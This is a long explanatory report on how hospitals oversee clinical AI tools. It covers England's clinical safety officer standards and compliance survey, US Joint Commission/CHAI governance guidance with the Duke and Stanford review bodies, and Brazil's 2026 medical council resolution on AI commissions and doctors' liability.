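The EU's AI Act lets each hospital decide who oversees its AI, but the National Health Service (NHS) in England requires a clinical safety officer (CSO), a registered clinician who approves the safety assessment. Two NHS standards on the clinical risks of health software set this requirement, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys the product. The X-ray program in an English hospital should therefore have two CSOs, one working for the manufacturer and one for the hospital. EU device law requires a person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC) only on the manufacturer's side.

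The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the training of thousands of CSOs among the standards' achievements, but acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address AI.

### Qualifications and reach

A clinical safety officer (CSO) must be a senior clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, with current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. Under the standards, the CSO should also understand risk management but doesn't need any knowledge of machine learning, even to approve the safety assessment of a language model. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues report in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that new CSOs typically get 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it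 in online modules they work through alone.

Professional registration gives a clinical safety officer's approval some weight, because the General Medical Council could investigate a doctor who approved an assessment they knew to be false. A person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC) need not belong to a regulated profession.

Both standards apply to products that provide electronic information for health and social care, whether or not the law counts them as medical devices. This breadth is useful for AI products such as ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A scribe that only transcribes and summarises is not a device, so its manufacturer may never have to show the MHRA any evidence. The manufacturer still needs a CSO if it wants NHS customers, and so does each hospital that uses the scribe.

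Many clinicians apparently don't know this. NHS England's chief clinical information officer wrote to the service about scribes in 2025, and Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, describe the letter as a wake-up call. They say they often see well-meaning staff start using digital tools without understanding the safety requirements. Both are consultants who sell safety services, but their survey of NHS organisations, described below, is consistent with their impression.

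### The scribe at its manufacturer

The manufacturer's CSO oversees a search for ways the scribe could harm a patient. The team records each hazard in a hazard log, along with its causes, the possible harm and the controls against it. The team also rates how severe and how likely the harm is, before and after the controls are applied.

Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and the AI scribe writes "fifty". The cause might be background noise, an unfamiliar accent or the model's tendency to produce plausible text, and the harm might be an overdose. As a control, the scribe could highlight every dose in the draft and let the doctor replay that moment of the recording. The team would test whether doctors then catch more of the errors, and the clinical safety officer would judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

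An omission is harder to control than a visible error. A doctor may notice a wrong dose on the screen, but if the scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing there reminds the doctor of it. The log for a scribe should also cover invented findings, such as an examination that never took place, and notes filed under the wrong patient.

All this evidence makes up the clinical safety case. A shorter document, the clinical safety case report, summarises it and argues that the product is safe enough for its intended use. The CSO approves the report, and the manufacturer can then give it to every customer.

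### The scribe at the hospital

The hospital's clinical safety officer can start from the manufacturer's report but can't simply adopt it. Its main control is probably that a clinician reads each draft before filing it, and only the hospital can ensure this happens.

Suppose 60 clinicians each use the scribe for 20 patients a day, and one draft in 500 contains a wrong dose. That makes two or three wrong doses a day. If clinicians catch 90 per cent of them, about one every four days reaches a patient's record. If they catch 70 per cent, three times as many get through. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt the higher figure. The CSO could check by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many the clinicians correct, and could ask how many minutes the clinic timetable allows for reading drafts.

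Other hazards depend on where the scribe is used. An emergency department is noisier than an outpatient clinic, and a consultation through an interpreter involves three speakers and two languages. The hospital's CSO might approve the scribe for outpatients but keep it out of the emergency department until someone has tested it there. The manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but every organisation that deploys the scribe needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

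Both CSOs still have work to do after the hospital starts using the scribe. The manufacturer has to reconsider the risks after changing the product or learning of an incident, and the hospital has to assess the risks of updates and of withdrawing the scribe. If the manufacturer installs a new language model that spells drug names better but writes shorter notes, then before release its CSO should reopen the hazard log and check whether the notes omit allergies. The hospital's CSO then has to decide whether the local assessment still holds.

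Having a CSO at both the hospital and the manufacturer helps most when something goes wrong. A clinician who finds an allergy missing can tell the hospital's CSO, who can ask colleagues whether they have seen the same thing and then contact the manufacturer's CSO. The manufacturer's CSO can find out whether other hospitals have the problem. But the officers can act only on changes they know about, and an unannounced update to a supplier's foundation model could make both safety cases out of date.

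The CSO's main power is to withhold approval. A hospital that goes ahead without it departs from the standard, but this may go undetected because no central body monitors compliance.

### The duty to "have regard"

Some official descriptions make the standards sound more binding than they are in law. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, which is guidance for developers, calls compliance "legally required", and the consultation page for the recent review calls the standards mandatory. But NHS England's supporting information for that review explains that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" them. This duty is weaker than a duty to comply, but a body must still take the standard seriously and should have a good reason for departing from it.

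The legal basis for the standards is section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. An amendment that took effect in July 2025 replaced "have regard to" in that section with "must comply", and since February 2026 the section has also allowed the duty to cover IT providers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers, but the 2018 versions keep the weaker "have regard to" duty.

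For now, the pressure on manufacturers to comply with DCB0129 is mostly commercial. The standard is part of NHS England's published criteria for assessing digital products, and NHS organisations are not supposed to buy products that don't meet it. But a manufacturer loses little by not having a safety case if its customers never ask for one.

### What the 2025 survey found

In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards in England to find out how often these organisations follow the standards. Trusts run hospitals, ambulances and other services, while the boards plan and pay for care in a region. The researchers asked each organisation how many digital health tools it used and how many had a safety case report under each standard. They accepted answers until June and challenged organisations that claimed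 an exemption.

Of the 239 organisations, 204 (85.4 per cent) responded, and 178 of those said how many tools they used. They reported 14,747 deployments in total, with a product counted once for each organisation using it. Only 17.3 per cent of the deployments with usable data had safety cases under both standards, and 70.1 per cent had neither.

| Type of organisation | Median number of tools | Median share of tools fully assured | Share of all tools with no documented assurance |
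|---|---|---|---|
| Provider trusts, such as hospitals | 49 | 24.5% | 71.3% |
| Ambulance trusts | 13 | 26.4% | 53.8% |
| Integrated care boards | 3 | 43.2% | 15.6% |

The average organisation had fully assured 34.7 per cent of its tools, about twice the share for all tools combined, so organisations with many tools must have done worse than those with few. Thirteen organisations reported full assurance for every tool they used. The largest trust among them had 50 tools, and no trust with hundreds of tools reported full assurance.

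The researchers' main figure, more than 10,000 tools without assurance, is an extrapolation. Organisations reported 5,982 such deployments, and the researchers assumed that the rest of the 14,747 followed the same pattern. The estimate may be roughly right, but organisations counted their tools very differently. One provider trust reported three tools and another 1,115. One respondent included only its "five core" patient record systems. A trust probably looks better than it is if it leaves out small tools, and may look worse if it counts its purchasing software.

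Someone may also have assessed the risk even if the document is missing. One organisation replied that it doesn't ask for the manufacturer's safety case when buying, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and keeps no record of it. The researchers did not check the quality of the documents, so having one doesn't prove that anyone assessed the risk well. They know of safety cases that hospitals had copied from elsewhere or never updated.

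The survey covered all kinds of digital tools, so it has no separate rate for AI. New AI products may do somewhat better than average, since one trust said it didn't start its safety process until 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Older software without a safety case is sometimes called legacy debt. A council of CSOs argued in 2024 that systems that had run for years without trouble were probably less risky.

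Oskrochi and colleagues disagree and give a good example. From 2009 to 2016, errors in how one records system translated medical codes gave patients wrong scores on QRISK2, a calculator that predicts heart disease. Between 260,000 and 270,000 people were affected. Nobody noticed for seven years because a wrong risk score looks just like a right one. Errors from an X-ray program whose performance has drifted are hard to spot for the same reason. But the standards existed for most of that period, so a standard alone doesn't prevent such a fault.

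The survey is strong evidence that organisations don't follow the scheme consistently. It did not compare harm from assured and unassured tools, so it can't show how well the scheme works when organisations follow it. Two of the four researchers, Oskrochi and Grimes, sell clinical safety services and would benefit from more demand for CSOs, which is a reason for caution about their recommendations. The counts, however, came from the NHS organisations themselves. The chair of a CSO council called the findings "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

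### Too many tools for each officer

In August 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, which used the free-text answers and CSOs' working hours. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises it. By then 211 organisations had responded, and 163 of them had given hours. Those 163 had the equivalent of about one full-time CSO each on average. The average was 1.3 for trusts and 0.4 for integrated care boards.

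These averages leave little time for each product. Provider trusts had 107 tools on average, so 1.3 full-time CSOs, each working 220 days a year, would have less than three days a year per tool. If a manufacturer updates its scribe every month, that is less than two hours per update, even if the CSOs do nothing else for the product. Real capacity is probably lower, because the free-text answers suggest that most CSOs do the work alongside another job, and 22 organisations couldn't say how much time they spent on it.

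Eleven organisations had made the CSO role part of a senior post, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. A chief nurse can delay a launch more easily than a junior pharmacist can, and a CSO sometimes needs the confidence to challenge senior managers during a purchase. But a chief nurse is also unlikely to have time to read a hazard log, and the researchers add that people in such posts get too little practice to become good at the work.

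The CSO is also less independent than they should be. Oskrochi and colleagues compare the role with that of a data protection officer, whom an employer may not dismiss or penalise for doing the job. The NHS standards seem to contain no equivalent protection. A hospital CSO who refuses to approve the scribe may be blocking a project that their line manager has promised to the board.

More CSOs alone would not solve the problem. The researchers found that staff often misunderstood the standards, that organisations had no list of their own software, and that the checks worked poorly. They want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, to enforce the standards, and they propose levels of competence for CSOs. They also propose assessing products centrally and managing risk locally. This would save the most time, because one national team could measure how often the scribe gets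 doses wrong while each hospital's CSO concentrated on noise, interpreters and reading time. Hospitals would also depend more on the national team, whose mistakes would affect all of them at once.

### The review of the standards

NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers, CSOs and other experts. All of the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements. They also said the standards lacked AI governance and guidance on modern development, in which companies release small changes continuously. Many participants favoured stricter rules for riskier products, similar to the risk classes in device law. They considered current ways of securing compliance insufficient and asked for clearer consequences for non-compliance.

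The groups included CSOs, so their support for a scheme that requires CSOs is unsurprising. Their criticism of enforcement is more persuasive because the 2025 survey found the same weakness using a different method.

A public consultation followed and closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England will next publish a response report setting out how it proposes to revise the standards. New guidance and templates may come quickly, but other changes will take longer. For AI, three changes would make the most difference: a duty to comply with the standards instead of a duty to have regard to them, protected hours for the CSO, and a requirement for the manufacturer to tell the hospital's CSO before it changes a model.

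### The National Commission's evidence on responsibility

While NHS England was reviewing its standards, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advised the MHRA, was working on the wider rules. Alastair Denniston, a hospital doctor, and Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner, led the commission.

Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and included questions about liability and responsibility. It drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), and 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety. People who answer a call for evidence tend to have a complaint, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion in general.

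At their second meeting, members of the National AI Commission agreed that unclear liability was a "significant blocker" to the adoption of AI, according to the minutes. A hospital that doesn't know whether it or the manufacturer would pay for an AI scribe's mistake has a good reason to postpone buying one.

The Commission published MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* on 10 September 2026. In the foreword, Denniston and Hughes write that people wanted reassurance "that accountability remains clear". One of the report's three chapters is about responsibility across the whole health system.

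### How a clinician comes to absorb the blame

The scribe illustrates the Commission's worry about clinicians as a "liability sink". A doctor might have ten minutes after a clinic to approve notes for 20 patients. If one note leaves out an allergy, another doctor could later prescribe penicillin and the patient could have a severe reaction. The patient's record would show the first doctor's name on the note, but not that the manufacturer chose a model that drops details from long conversations or that the hospital set the timetable.

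The same thing could happen to a CSO. If the hospital's CSO had approved the scribe based on a safety case that never mentioned omissions, an investigator would easily find the CSO's signature. The standards offer some protection because they place overall accountability on the organisation's top management. Oskrochi and colleagues expect that a patient's lawyers could use missing safety cases as evidence that the organisation was reckless. CSOs have some further protection if they object in writing or record that two hours were not enough to assess an update.

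If a patient of an NHS hospital wins a negligence claim, the hospital ordinarily pays through a scheme run by NHS Resolution, the body that handles claims against the NHS in England. The doctor doesn't usually pay personally but may face a disciplinary investigation, and the General Medical Council has no power to investigate a software company. Clearer rules on compensation would therefore solve only part of the problem of who takes the blame. On the day the Commission reported, NHS Resolution published guidance on how its schemes apply when NHS organisations use AI.

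### Sharing responsibility without losing it

The Commission proposes a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have defined duties. According to HTN, the Commission also wants clear responsibilities throughout a product's life, strong governance of how organisations introduce and monitor AI, and a toolkit to help organisations judge whether they are ready for AI. Bone (2026) reports in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* that professionals need clarity about their own role.

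In the scribe example, this could mean that the manufacturer answers for how often the model omits an allergy, the hospital for giving doctors time to read the notes, and the doctor for reading them with reasonable care. Each would then be responsible for something they can change. Contracts would have to supply much of the detail. For example, they would need to require the manufacturer to announce a new model, so that the hospital can manage its risks, and the hospital to report omissions, so that the manufacturer can count them.

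Sharing responsibility can also mean that no one is held accountable. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* argues that the greatest danger is poorly defined responsibility rather than shared responsibility. It calls for explicit accountability that does not overlap, supported by people such as CSOs.

This is right about defining responsibilities but goes too far in opposing overlap. Several people should be able to catch a missing allergy, because any one of them may overlook it. It would be better to give each task a single owner and let the checks overlap. One person at the manufacturer would be responsible for testing for omissions, one at the hospital would be responsible for monitoring notes, and both would be expected to report problems.

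The two CSOs are obvious candidates for these tasks because their posts already exist, but they would need far more time than they have now. A readiness toolkit could help if it included questions such as how many hours the CSO has for this product and who does the work when the CSO is on holiday. A hospital that couldn't answer would have good reason to delay the scribe. ai@cam argues that the practices that develop on wards will shape how AI is used, and that these practices depend on local knowledge as well as regulation.

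### The complaint about liability law

Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors in claims and disciplinary cases, welcomed the Commission's recognition of the liability sink. But its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, said it was disappointing that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Medical Protection argues that a clearer law would protect doctors from blame for software errors and encourage developers to design safer products.

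The Consumer Protection Act 1987 already makes a producer liable for harm from a defective product, even without proof of negligence, but it is unsettled whether software on its own counts as a product. If it doesn't, the patient with the penicillin reaction has to prove that someone was careless, which is easier against the doctor who signed the note than against a company whose model the patient can't inspect.

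Medical Protection has an interest in moving costs from doctors to manufacturers, but its argument is sound, particularly about incentives. A manufacturer that pays for omissions has a financial reason to reduce them. The gain would be less direct for doctors employed by the NHS, because NHS Resolution's schemes already cover the compensation. Doctors in private practice would gain more because they need their own cover. However, small manufacturers would probably pay more for insurance, and some might leave the market.

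The Commission's model would define the duties of the manufacturer, the hospital and the doctor before anyone is harmed, while a change in liability law would affect who pays afterwards. If those duties have no effect on who pays, a manufacturer can neglect its share at fairly little cost.

### The government's response

The government accepted the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026 and promised a coordinated approach across the UK. According to MHRA, the government's response sets initial priorities and first steps for each recommendation. None of this changes DCB0129 or DCB0160, which NHS England revises through its own process and which apply only in England. A UK-wide model of responsibility would therefore need a different arrangement in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, or an agreement to adopt similar standards there.

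On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out ways to regulate AI devices. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on post-market surveillance and on managing devices safely throughout their lives. The phase would be a good opportunity to test the link between the two CSOs. A trial could introduce a known fault into a copy of the X-ray program running on stored films, then measure how many days pass before the hospital's CSO hears of it and how many more before the manufacturer's CSO does.

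## AI committees in hospitals: the United States and Brazil

England's safety standards require each hospital to have a named clinician who approves its software. In the United States, the Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditor, has issued voluntary advice since September 2025 that hospitals make a governance group responsible for AI and choose someone to lead the work. Brazil's national medical council goes further and requires some institutions to set up an AI commission, which the European Union, England and the FDA do not.

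### Hospitals that build or adapt their own AI

By 2026 three-quarters of US health systems were using at least one AI application, up from 59 per cent a year earlier, according to Davis's *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of an online guide to AI governance. Hospitals buy much of this software, but some also act as developers by retraining bought models on their own patients' data or building models from scratch, as the Mayo Clinic did with its 17 radiology algorithms.

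Academic medical centres, the hospitals attached to medical schools, mostly treat the AI they build themselves as exempt from FDA oversight, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. If a hospital builds its own X-ray program on that basis, nobody outside the hospital has checked the training data or the threshold. The FDA's quality rules would require a commercial manufacturer to keep design records and have a complaints procedure, but the hospital has these only if it chooses to.

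Hospitals that buy all their AI still need some review of their own. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, points out that American developers don't have to disclose any specific information when they pitch a tool to a hospital, and that they may disclaim liability in the contract. A hospital therefore learns about a model's weaknesses mainly by asking the developer or testing the model.

UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes a model that several health systems used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model performed poorly, and people attributed this to one of its predictors, which was whether a doctor had prescribed intravenous antibiotics. Such a predictor looks excellent in stored records because patients with sepsis nearly always get antibiotics, but it is almost useless on the ward because a doctor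 who has prescribed them already suspects an infection.

A doctor would probably spot this quickly in the list of predictors, but a data scientist might not, and the doctor would see the list only if someone in purchasing had asked for it. This is a good reason to review models in a group. An expert interviewed by Penn LDI cites a sepsis model sold by the records company Epic as evidence that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

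In October 2026, provider groups were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. That is fair when a hospital buys a product whose model it can't inspect, but by the same argument, a hospital is responsible for any model it has built or retrained.

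### The Joint Commission's guidance

Most US hospitals hold Joint Commission accreditation, which they can use to qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. They therefore pay attention to the organisation's advice even when it is optional. The Joint Commission wrote its AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems, technology companies and patient groups, and the two released it on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). The law firm Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes it as non-binding.

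The Joint Commission and CHAI's *Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It covers far more than medical devices. It counts software that schedules appointments or codes bills as health AI, so it applies to an ambient scribe whether or not the FDA considers the scribe a device.

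Under the first element, a hospital should have a formal governance structure for AI, which may be part of an existing body. The structure should include at least one designated person with "appropriate technology expertise, ideally in AI if available", to lead the implementation and use of AI across the organisation. The hospital's board should get regular updates on how staff use AI and what results it produces.

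The guidance suggests whose expertise the group could draw on:

- executives
- compliance and ethics staff
- IT, cybersecurity and privacy specialists
- people who handle safety incidents
- clinicians or managers from the relevant department
- people whom the tools affect, such as staff, patients and carers.

The guidance lists all of these members "as appropriate", so a hospital can leave any of them out. The list includes no statistician or data scientist, although detecting drift is largely a statistical job. A hospital could follow the guidance closely and still have nobody on its committee who can tell whether a jump in the X-ray program's flags is larger than chance would explain.

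The group's powers are also vague. It is "responsible for aiding in" the management of AI tools, from selection to oversight. The guidance doesn't specify whether the group can refuse a tool that the head of radiology wants, or who may switch one off. A hospital that wants its committee to have these powers has to write them into the committee's terms of reference.

Under the guidance, the governance group should oversee AI tools that the hospital has built as well as those it has bought, but the document is "not intended to direct the development of AI tools" or to validate their effectiveness. It therefore helps a hospital decide whether to put an in-house X-ray program into use, but offers little help in checking whether the test films were independent of the training films.

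### Monitoring and reporting under the guidance

The advice on monitoring is more concrete. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and evaluated bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. The contract should specify who monitors the tool afterwards. The hospital's policy should identify the responsible parties. Tools that drive clinical decisions should be checked more often than those that help with paperwork.

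The guidance also recommends a channel for vendors to tell the people who monitor a tool about changes to the model, since an update may call for an unplanned check. England's two clinical safety officers lack such a channel when a supplier updates a model without warning. But the guidance is voluntary for both vendors and hospitals, so a vendor can refuse a contract clause that requires it to announce updates, and a small hospital probably has to accept that.

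When something goes wrong, the hospital should treat it as a patient safety event and report it, without identifying itself, to an independent organisation that can share the lesson. One option is a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects such reports in confidence. If four hospitals separately report that the X-ray program misses tumours after a particular scanner upgrade, the organisation can see a pattern that no single hospital could.

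The Joint Commission and CHAI say they prefer voluntary reporting because it reduces the potential for "stifling regulatory burden". Confidentiality probably makes hospitals more willing to report, but it also prevents patients from finding out which hospital had the fault. Because reporting is voluntary, a hospital with something to hide can choose not to report it. Hospitals can still report device problems through the FDA's channels, and under the guidance they should do so too.

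### Playbooks and a certificate

The guidance left practical detail for later documents. On 27 May 2026 CHAI published eight governance playbooks with baseline controls, examples and tools. More than 150 people who lead AI work in health care contributed to them, according to CHAI (2026). Healthcare Dive reported that one playbook covers organisational structures, including how to create a governance committee and a framework for assessing tools.

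CHAI's slides for CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, outline a possible structure with a governance lead, a cross-functional committee, a process for staff to submit new tools, and set paths for escalating a problem or overriding a system. This fills much of the gap in the original guidance, because an escalation path has to end with someone who can decide.

The Joint Commission followed in June 2026 with a voluntary certification, which the playbooks "directly informed", according to CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). US hospitals and health systems can apply without holding Joint Commission accreditation, as MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026) notes. The standards cover five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validation; and transparency, education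 and training. The certificate applies to the organisation and does not validate any AI product, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*.

Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn the certification for responsible use of AI. The network's *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026) states that the certification involved a review of how it manages safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. For a patient, this is modest evidence, because it shows only that an outside body found the network has a process for catching a fault in something like the X-ray program. It will take some years of incidents to show whether the process catches faults in practice.

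Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that critics of CHAI, including the venture capital firm a16z, saw its leadership as dominated by organisations such as Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. They feared that large companies would gain control over who can sell medical AI. CHAI also dropped a plan for assurance labs, some of which might have been housed at academic medical centres. Venture investors have their own reasons to dislike gatekeepers, but the loss of the labs still matters to hospitals, because without a shared place to test models, each hospital has to do its own testing or go without testing.

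### Review bodies at Duke and Stanford

Some academic centres had working review bodies before any of this guidance existed. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) describes the one at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. It began adding models to its portfolio in January 2021 and was managing 52 when the paper was written.

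A model at Duke goes through four phases: development, silent evaluation, effectiveness evaluation and general deployment. It must pass a review before moving to the next phase. In silent evaluation, the model runs on current patients' data, but clinicians don't see its output. For the X-ray program, this would mean scoring every new film for some weeks while radiologists read as usual, then comparing the scores with their reports.

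Automation bias can't distort the comparison because the radiologists haven't seen the scores. A hospital that skips the silent phase may have to hide the output from its radiologists later to get a comparison equally free of that bias.

A committee overseeing fifty-two models would have to review one a week to cover each of them once a year, in addition to handling new proposals, retrained versions and alarms. If it met monthly, it would have to review four or five established models at every meeting, so most of the reading would have to happen beforehand. In practice this requires paid staff, which a small hospital may not be able to afford.

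Stanford Health Care, in California, focuses more on whether a model is worth having. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) reports on assessments of six proposed AI systems. Each assessment included an ethical review, a simulation of how useful the model would be, financial projections and a plan for monitoring. Two of the six had moved on to planning and implementation.

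The simulation matters because an accurate model can still be of little use. Suppose the X-ray program correctly moves 30 urgent films a day to the front of the queue, but the department has only enough radiologists to read 20 of them early. The other ten wait about as long as before. A simulation of the reading queue would reveal this problem, which an accuracy test would miss, and the hospital might do better to hire another radiologist.

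Both accounts come from people involved in the work they describe, and neither compares patient outcomes with and without the review. They are good evidence that an academic centre can run such a process and that the process can delay proposals, but they don't show that it prevents harm or that a hospital without a data science department could copy it.

### How many hospitals test their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of about 2,400 hospitals. Sixty-five per cent of the hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had tested them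 for bias.

Out of every 100 hospitals, 65 used predictive models, about 40 had checked the models' accuracy locally, and fewer than 30 had checked for bias. Hospitals reported on themselves, which is more likely to have inflated these figures than lowered them. The survey also predates the Joint Commission's guidance.

The hospitals that tested models locally were more likely to have high operating margins, belong to a larger health system and build their own models. Hospitals with less money are therefore more likely to rely on the vendor's results. If vendors develop their models on data from large academic centres, small rural hospitals need local testing most, because their patients resemble the training data least.

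Stanford Medicine (2025) quotes Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, as saying that no US health system is "currently capable of validating an AI algorithm once it's in use". This seems to conflict with 61 per cent of users testing for accuracy, but Califf may mean a different kind of test. A hospital can test accuracy by running a model on last year's records. Finding out whether patients do better because of the model requires follow-up and a comparison group, and few hospitals attempt that. Taken literally, Califf's statement is probably too strong for a place like Duke, though it may well be right about most hospitals.

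Michelle Mello, a law professor who co-wrote a 2025 report on health care AI in the medical journal *JAMA*, makes the milder point that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they can evaluate it and that most lack the resources to assess it rigorously in-house (Stanford Law School, *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*, 2025).

### Why money alone won't close the gap

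A small hospital also has too few patients to test the program on. Suppose a rural hospital takes 3,000 chest X-rays a year and one patient in fifty has the disease. That gives 60 X-rays of patients with the disease, perhaps six of them from bedridden patients. If the program detects 90 per cent of disease in bedridden patients, it will miss at most one case in about 89 per cent of years. If it detects only 70 per cent, it will still miss at most one case in about 42 per cent of years. Even a committee of excellent statisticians could not reliably distinguish the two detection rates from one year's results.

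Hospitals can address this problem by pooling their results. A system with 30 such hospitals would have 180 diseased films from bedridden patients in a year. It would expect 18 misses at 90 per cent sensitivity and 54 at 70 per cent, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Belonging to a health system may therefore have benefits beyond money. Independent hospitals could get some of the same benefit by sending their results to the manufacturer or a regional group, provided that someone has agreed to combine them.

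CHAI's slides for community health centres list other limits: small compliance teams, little bargaining power with vendors, and staff turnover that interrupts training. The slides offer free templates and worksheets that save time in setting up a committee, but centres still have to find people to serve on it. IHI's *AI Governance*, based on work with ten health care organisations, also finds that practical guidance is scarce for organisations without a dedicated AI team.

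A full committee may be the wrong aim for such a hospital. It could instead make one existing safety manager responsible for AI, use only tools that a larger hospital has tested on similar patients, and refuse any contract that doesn't require notice of model changes. The Joint Commission's guidance allows this, since it encourages hospitals to use the quality and safety structures they already have.

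### Brazil's commission and technical director

Brazil has made some of this compulsory. The Federal Council of Medicine (CFM), which regulates the country's doctors, published Resolution 2.454 (2026) in the official gazette on 27 February 2026. The resolution took effect 180 days later, on 26 August, and also applies to systems already in use on that date.

Article 14 requires any medical institution or doctor that develops or contracts for an AI system to set up internal governance, including the measures in an annex. The annex makes the institution's technical director responsible for supervising AI and for its rules on safety, ethics and transparency. Brazilian rules already require medical institutions to have a technical director, who is a doctor. The resolution therefore adds AI to the duties of an existing post, whose holder the council can identify and discipline.

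The commission requirement is narrower, applying only to health institutions that adopt "sistemas próprios de IA" (their own AI systems). These institutions must create an AI and Telemedicine Commission, coordinated by a doctor and under the technical directorate. The commission must ensure that the institution carries out the annex and that people use the system ethically.

The resolution does not define "own" systems. A hospital that builds an X-ray program plainly has its own system. One that only licenses the program from a company probably doesn't, and can rely on its technical director alone. The resolution is unclear about a hospital that bought the program and retrained it on local X-rays. It is safer to assume that this hospital needs a commission, because nobody else has tested the retrained version.

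The resolution requires a doctor to coordinate the commission but does not specify the other members. It sets no minimum size or meeting schedule and does not require a data scientist, so a commission of three doctors who have never trained a model could comply.

| | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Brazilian resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a group | Any health care organisation that uses AI | Institutions that adopt their own AI systems |
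| Members | A suggested range of expertise | A doctor as coordinator; the rest unspecified |
| Named person | At least one lead with technology expertise | The technical director, a doctor |
| Who hears from the group or stands above it | The hospital's board | The technical directorate |
| Power to stop a system | Unspecified | Unspecified for the commission, but the institution must discontinue a system with grave bias that it can't remove |
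| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding professional rule, on disputed authority |

### What the commission has to check

The annex requires the institution, through its commission, to monitor the system's outputs continuously and break the results down by population group to look for bias. If it finds undue bias, it must immediately adjust the model, retrain it on more balanced data or restrict its use. This is stricter than the American guidance, which asks hospitals to address bias "when possible". The rural hospital's six films show that a small institution would find the rule hard to follow, because it can monitor continuously and still learn very little.

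The annex requires the institution to discontinue a system that has grave bias that cannot be removed, as provided in Article 10, paragraph 2. However, Article 10 is a list of patients' rights and has no paragraph 2. The duty to discontinue the system is still clear enough from the annex itself, but the resolution does not provide a procedure or settle who decides.

Institutions must also assess each system's risk before using it and classify it as low, medium, high or unacceptable. A second annex describes only the first three categories. Medium-risk systems support important decisions, but a professional can catch an error before it does harm. High-risk systems directly influence critical decisions or act on their own with serious clinical consequences, and they need regular audits and continuous monitoring.

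The X-ray program could fit either category. A radiologist reads every film, which suggests medium risk, and the annex presumes that the doctor's intervention will prevent harm. The experiments on automation bias make this doubtful. A careful commission would therefore test how often its own radiologists catch the program's errors before classifying it as medium risk.

### Doctors' responsibility and the council's authority

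Brazil's resolution directly addresses the worry that clinicians become a "liability sink", though not very consistently. Doctors remain fully responsible for medical acts they carry out with AI, but they also have a right to protection from undue liability for failures attributable solely to the AI, if it is proved that they used it diligently and critically. A radiologist who accepted a wrong result in the two-hundredth film of a shift might find that hard to prove. It would help if the commission kept records of workload and of the program's known faults.

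Individual doctors may decline to use a system, or switch it off, if they judge it inadequate in a given situation, a power that most rules leave unclear. They take responsibility for that decision. The radiologist on duty on a Friday evening, for example, could stop relying on the X-ray program's flags without first finding the technical director, though someone would still have to tell the other radiologists. Institutions should not impose targets that override doctors' conduct.

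Regional medical councils enforce the resolution. The Brazilian Medical Association's (AMB) booklet on digital health (2026) advises institutions to set up their governance structure, designate the responsible technical director and review their contracts before the resolution takes effect. After that, according to the booklet, the councils will begin inspections and offenders will face sanctions.

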